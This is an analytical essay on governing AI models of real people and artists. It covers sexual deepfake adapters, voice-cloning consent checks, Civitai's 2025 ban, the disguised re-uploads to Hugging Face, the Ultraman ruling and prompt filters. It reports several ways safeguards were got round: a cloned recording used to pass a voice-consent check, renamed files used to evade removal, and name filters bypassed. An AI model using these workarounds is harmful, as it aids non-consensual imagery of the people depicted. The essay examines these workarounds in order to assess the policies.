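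Rules on tools for making sexual images usually depend on the kind of image rather than the person shown. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 proposed making it an offence to possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. A rule of this kind can cover a "nudifying" app that works on anyone's photo, which the Tennessee law might not cover because the app doesn't target a particular person.

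A law against sexual image generators might not cover an adapter that makes nude images recognisable as a particular actress. The adapter supplies only her face, so it isn't a sexual tool by itself, and the nudity comes from a separate base model that isn't aimed at her. Tennessee's rule would cover the adapter because its purpose is to produce her likeness.

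## How platforms govern models of one person

An actress who finds an adapter of her face online can sue the person who made it, if she can identify them. Companies can often act sooner. The maker may have paid a service to train the model, and usually needs a website to distribute it. The website needs a payment company, and people who don't run the model themselves need an online generator. Any of these companies can refuse service, but someone with a good graphics card can avoid them all by training an adapter at home and emailing it to a friend.

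### Training services

A company that fine-tunes models for customers receives the data before training, so it could ask for proof of permission then. OpenAI's terms instead require customers to promise that they hold the necessary rights to whatever they upload. OpenAI also screens training files, but for harmful content.

Research on novelists accidentally tested this arrangement. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the complete works of 30 living authors through OpenAI's service, and Liu and colleagues later fine-tuned models from both OpenAI and Google on copyrighted novels. Neither company's checks prevented this, and a customer who believes that fair use covers the training can make the promise in good faith. The promise therefore does more to settle who is to blame than to keep books out of the training data.

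A stricter service could compare uploads with a database of published books. That would detect an attempt to train a model on Murakami's novels, but it would also stop Murakami from doing so himself unless he could prove his identity. OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning makes the question less pressing for OpenAI, but it also removes a point where somebody could check uploads. Builders who train open models on their own machines don't have to promise a service anything about the text they use.

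Civitai could have checked almost every stage of making images with AI, because it hosts models, runs an image generator and trains adapters for its users. The company reported that people used its site to train 446,000 LoRA adapters in 2024 (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025).

The developer of the base model can also make some adapters harder to build. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on loosely filtered web pictures, including pornography, but filtered out adult content for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 models with sexual tags on Civitai built on the first versions and 186 built on version 2. They also quote a Reddit user who found version 2 poor at celebrities and artists as well as sexual images.

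Filtering was probably less effective than the fall from 37,075 to 186 sexual models suggests. People built about 49 sexual models for every 100 others on the first versions, and about 20 for every 100 on version 2, so the number of non-sexual models also fell, from roughly 76,000 to 900. Most of the drop therefore came from people building far fewer models of any kind on version 2. Some avoided version 2 because of the filtering, and could easily do so because the first versions were still available.

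### Consent checks for cloned voices

Voice companies can ask the speaker to read a sentence aloud, then compare that recording with the voice the customer wants to clone. A similar check would be hard to create for novels. ElevenLabs requires the voice check for its professional clones, which it trains on longer recordings of one speaker. For instant clones, it has asked customers only to confirm that they have permission.

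The stricter check therefore applies to the single-person model, while a scammer who needs one convincing phone call would probably use the instant clone. Checking professional cloning carefully makes sense because it produces a better and more durable copy, but the person recorded has as much interest in refusing an instant clone.

In March 2025 the non-profit Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no effective technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed. The other two, from Descript and Resemble AI, made it harder to clone someone's voice without permission. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are suing Lovo.

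An earlier test shows how people can get round such measures. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used six services to try to generate false statements in the voices of eight politicians, and got a convincing clip in 193 of 240 attempts. Some services required a fresh recording of the speaker, so the testers generated one with another company's voice-cloning tool. ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but not those from the European Union. Lists of forbidden voices can protect prominent people, but they won't include private individuals. Both tests are old for this technology, and the companies may have tightened their checks since.

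Even a perfect voice match would show only that the speaker had read the consent statement aloud. Unless the cloning company contacted the actor directly, a client like the ones Lehrman and Sage describe could put the statement in a script and tell the actor it was a sample.

### Civitai's retreat from models of real people

In 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which let users offer a reward in Buzz, a virtual currency sold at 1,000 to the dollar, for a model or picture they wanted. The technology news site 404 Media soon found many bounties for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* also describes one for a private person with no significant public presence online. Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer and the subject of another bounty, said she didn't know what she could do about it.

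*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 (about 7%) were for a real person's likeness, and 289 of those targeted women. The average bounty was about $5 or $6, so price was not a major obstacle to ordering a model of someone.

Civitai first responded with a notice on the bounty page, instructing users to make only work-safe, non-commercial images of the person and explaining how that person could have the bounty removed. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%). The people depicted would also have to find the page to see the removal instructions.

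In four bounties, the poster claimed to be requesting a model of themselves or their spouse. One poster said the woman in the example pictures was his wife, but only after other users questioned the request. Civitai gave her no way to confirm this.

In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for real people, but users kept posting them. Elsewhere on the site, users could still make money from models of real people until April 2025, when Civitai ended this and made such content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes that month's changes, which also banned several kinds of extreme content, to pressure from payment companies.

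The changes didn't satisfy Civitai's card processor. It cut the site off in May, and Civitai announced that it would pause card payments from May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On May 22, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The ban covered both celebrities and private people, and included non-sexual images and fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford.

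Civitai gave two reasons for the change. It called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week. It also cited two new laws, the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which was signed that week.

Payment companies' demands explain the timing and breadth of the ban much better than the laws do. The American law concerns people who publish intimate images and the sites that show them, so it gave Civitai no reason to delete a harmless adapter of Harrison Ford. A payment company that doesn't want to be associated with deepfakes can ignore such distinctions and demand a rule that is easy to check, and the site has to accept it or find another way to take money.

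Pressure from the payment companies worked faster than Civitai's own rules had, but those companies are unelected, and Civitai's users could not appeal to them. The ban also removed models that their subjects might have welcomed. Civitai said it was working on standards for verifying consent, which could allow some models to return.

Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and depictions of real celebrities under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Kamachee and colleagues left Tensor.Art out of their May 2026 search of model-sharing sites because of its active moderation. This suggests the site was still restricting pornography then, but it doesn't show whether the celebrity restriction is still in force.

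In April 2026, Civitai moved its full catalogue and its adult content to a separate site that accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's marketing page. If so, the pressure from card companies that led to the 2025 ban no longer affects that site. Keeping models of real people off it would depend on the law and Civitai's own willingness.

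### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and they worked faster after the announcement. By July 2025 they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported.

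The uploaders disguised the files with names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. A separate website matched the old Civitai listings to the new copies. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had given the reporter a list of the deleted models, which made it possible to trace them.

Their list included each file's hash, a number calculated from the file's contents that identifies it like a fingerprint. Hugging Face could have checked new uploads against these hashes and blocked exact copies, even if they had been renamed. Any change to a file would defeat this check, but the uploaders would have had to alter thousands of files, and their own index would have been harder to maintain.

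The files may not have broken Hugging Face's rules. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as a basis for the rules, including consent to how people's identities are represented. The policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans sexual content made without explicit consent, along with content that violates privacy or intellectual property. But 404 Media points out that it doesn't explicitly ban models of real people. The ban on sexual content might not cover an adapter of an actress's face, even if most people who download it want it for pornography.

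Hugging Face has sometimes interpreted its rules more strictly. It earlier removed several models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing, and one of its founders said that impersonation without consent broke the terms of use. Yet similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. If Hugging Face had applied the founder's interpretation consistently, it would also have had to remove most of the 5,000 adapters.

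The company did not answer 404 Media's questions about them. When another news site, Transformer, sent it links to particular models for making sexual images of celebrities, it removed some of them but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In 2026 Transformer found many others, including models of senior American political figures. Its article *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that most of the users it had identified the year before still had accounts.

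Hugging Face therefore seems to remove models mainly after someone outside the company finds them. This works badly for disguised files, and worst for private people, who have no reporters looking for models of them.

### Whether the removals worked

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media, and within about two months the archivists had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them, or roughly one in ten, to a major site. The share that survived must be higher, because people also kept copies on their own computers and shared them elsewhere.

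Cui and colleagues report a much more discouraging number from early 2026. Nearly all the sexual models that users of a 4chan board linked to were on a single archive site, and their original host had deleted 63% of those at least once. But the researchers counted only links that still worked, which excludes models that had vanished completely, so the figure doesn't show that most deleted models survive.

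The evidence that users moved elsewhere is also incomplete. *It Takes a Forum* found that 4chan users mentioned adapters and similar resources more often in July and August 2025, soon after the ban, and then less often again. Its authors suggest that Civitai's users may have moved to the forum, but the data begin in June, after the ban, and so can't show how common such mentions were before it.

One user complained in July 2025 that people had had to make new private adapters since Civitai's ban, and that adapters of two female celebrities could not be found. The study also found guides with links to 156 adapters of 141 famous women. These were shared by torrent, which passes files directly between users, so there is no host to complain to. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the researchers finished their paper.

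This kind of inconvenience can matter. On the board in that study, people posted 17,702 requests for images, and the researchers' software detected a reply with an image or a tool for only 62 of them. The software probably missed some replies, and the board that Cui and colleagues studied had far more people willing to help. Still, many people who want these images can't or won't make them without help, and fewer of them will use a model that takes an evening to find than one they can download with a click.

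Kamachee and colleagues also argue that safeguards are still worthwhile after some harmful models have been released. Celebrity adapters did become harder to find, which supports their argument. But no study compared how many sexual images people made before and after the ban, so the evidence doesn't show that the total fell. The ban also did little for victims whose abusers needed only one photograph and a general model.

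Blocking models before publication would probably achieve more than deleting them later, which is why Cui and colleagues recommend it. Civitai hosted models of real people for more than two years before banning them, and by then Hawkins and colleagues had counted millions of downloads.

### Models of an artist's style

These rules don't help an illustrator whose style somebody has copied. Civitai's ban applies to depictions of real people, and a model that draws castles in Hollie Mengert's style doesn't depict her. Hugging Face still hosts the model trained on her pictures. Its policy also has no rule about style, only a general ban on infringing intellectual property.

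An artist can send the host a copyright complaint. Under American law, a host has to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice if it wants protection from liability for its users' uploads, and the uploader can dispute the notice. The notice has to identify a work that the material infringes, which is easy if the model's page displays one of the artist's paintings or the uploader has also shared the training pictures. It is much harder if the page contains only the adapter, because courts disagree about whether a model's weights are a copy of the works used to train it.

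For pictures that Mengert's clients own, the client would have to send the notice, and a company like Disney might not care enough about one hobbyist's model to do so.

Asking for the removal of a name is more realistic. Ogbogu Kalu renamed his model voluntarily, and a host could require the same of other uploaders without deciding who owns a style. Adobe already has such a rule for AI pictures that people submit for sale. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* forbids artists' names in titles, keywords and prompts, as well as phrases such as "in the style of".

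A rule like this would stop imitations from crowding an artist's own work out of search results, one of the harms artists described. But someone could still make the same picture using an adapter with a generic name, and Adobe would have trouble telling how they had made it.

### What the Ultraman case means for hosts

Sites that ignore complaints may be held responsible for their users' adapters. The clearest example so far is the Hangzhou case about Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. A company with rights in the character sued a Chinese website where users could upload pictures, train a LoRA adapter on them and publish it. Some users had published adapters of Ultraman, which others could combine with the site's base model to make new pictures of him.

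The Hangzhou Internet Court decided in 2024 that the site had not infringed the copyright directly, because its users had chosen the pictures and trained the adapters. But it held the site liable for helping them. The court thought the site should have noticed the infringement and acted on it, because Ultraman is famous, the site displayed the adapters prominently, and it made money from the service. The court ordered the site to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000. An appeal court upheld the decision that December.

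The payment is too small to deter a successful company. The reasoning matters more, because under it a host can't wait for a complaint when the problem is obvious. It could also apply to an adapter labelled with a film star's name, although the star would rely on China's protection of portraits and voices instead of copyright. A site that sorts models under a "Celebrity" tag, as Civitai did, would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about them.

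It would help an unknown person much less, because a moderator who can recognise Ultraman can't tell whether a stranger's face belongs to the uploader, a consenting model or a former girlfriend. The archivists' disguised files are also hard to recognise, at least until somebody points them out. In these cases, a court following the Hangzhou reasoning would probably hold the host responsible only after a complaint.

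An illustrator could benefit from the Ultraman case if the adapter reproduces characters she created and still owns, because her position would be much like that of Ultraman's owner. The case does not help her if the adapter copies only her brushwork and colours. It has no authority outside China, and rules elsewhere may protect hosts better.

### Stopping a model while someone is using it

Companies that run models on their own computers have a last chance to intervene when a user asks for a picture or a piece of writing, because they can refuse particular requests. After a 404 Media investigation, Civitai began blocking prompts on its own generator that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. OctoML, which supplied the computing power, also took measures. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai soon told users that a possible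 new supplier might let them make sexual images again as early as the next day.

The supplier had leverage over the generator only until Civitai could find another supplier. Neither company could stop people from running adapters they had already downloaded on their own computers. A filter for celebrities' names can't protect someone whose name isn't on the list.

To protect artists, OpenAI had the image generator it launched in ChatGPT in March 2025 refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. It still allowed the styles of studios, and many users soon posted family photos redrawn to look like Studio Ghibli films. Hayao Miyazaki, the director most closely associated with that style, was alive and working at the time. The distinction suits a company that wants to refuse as few requests as possible, but it is hard to see why an artist who founds a studio should lose this protection.

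Writers had even less protection in the reader study, where ordinary GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all imitated living novelists when prompts named them. Refusing requests that named a novelist would have stopped the simplest of those prompts, but not one that described the novelist's style and included samples without giving a name. Users reportedly got round Suno's filter on musicians' names just as easily.

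Refusals also matter for tools that were not trained on one person. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined popular image tools that people can run directly on Hugging Face and found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. Of those, 83%, or about 61% of all monitored requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The tools are general image editors that work on any photo the user supplies, so they would still work if Hugging Face deleted every model of a single person.
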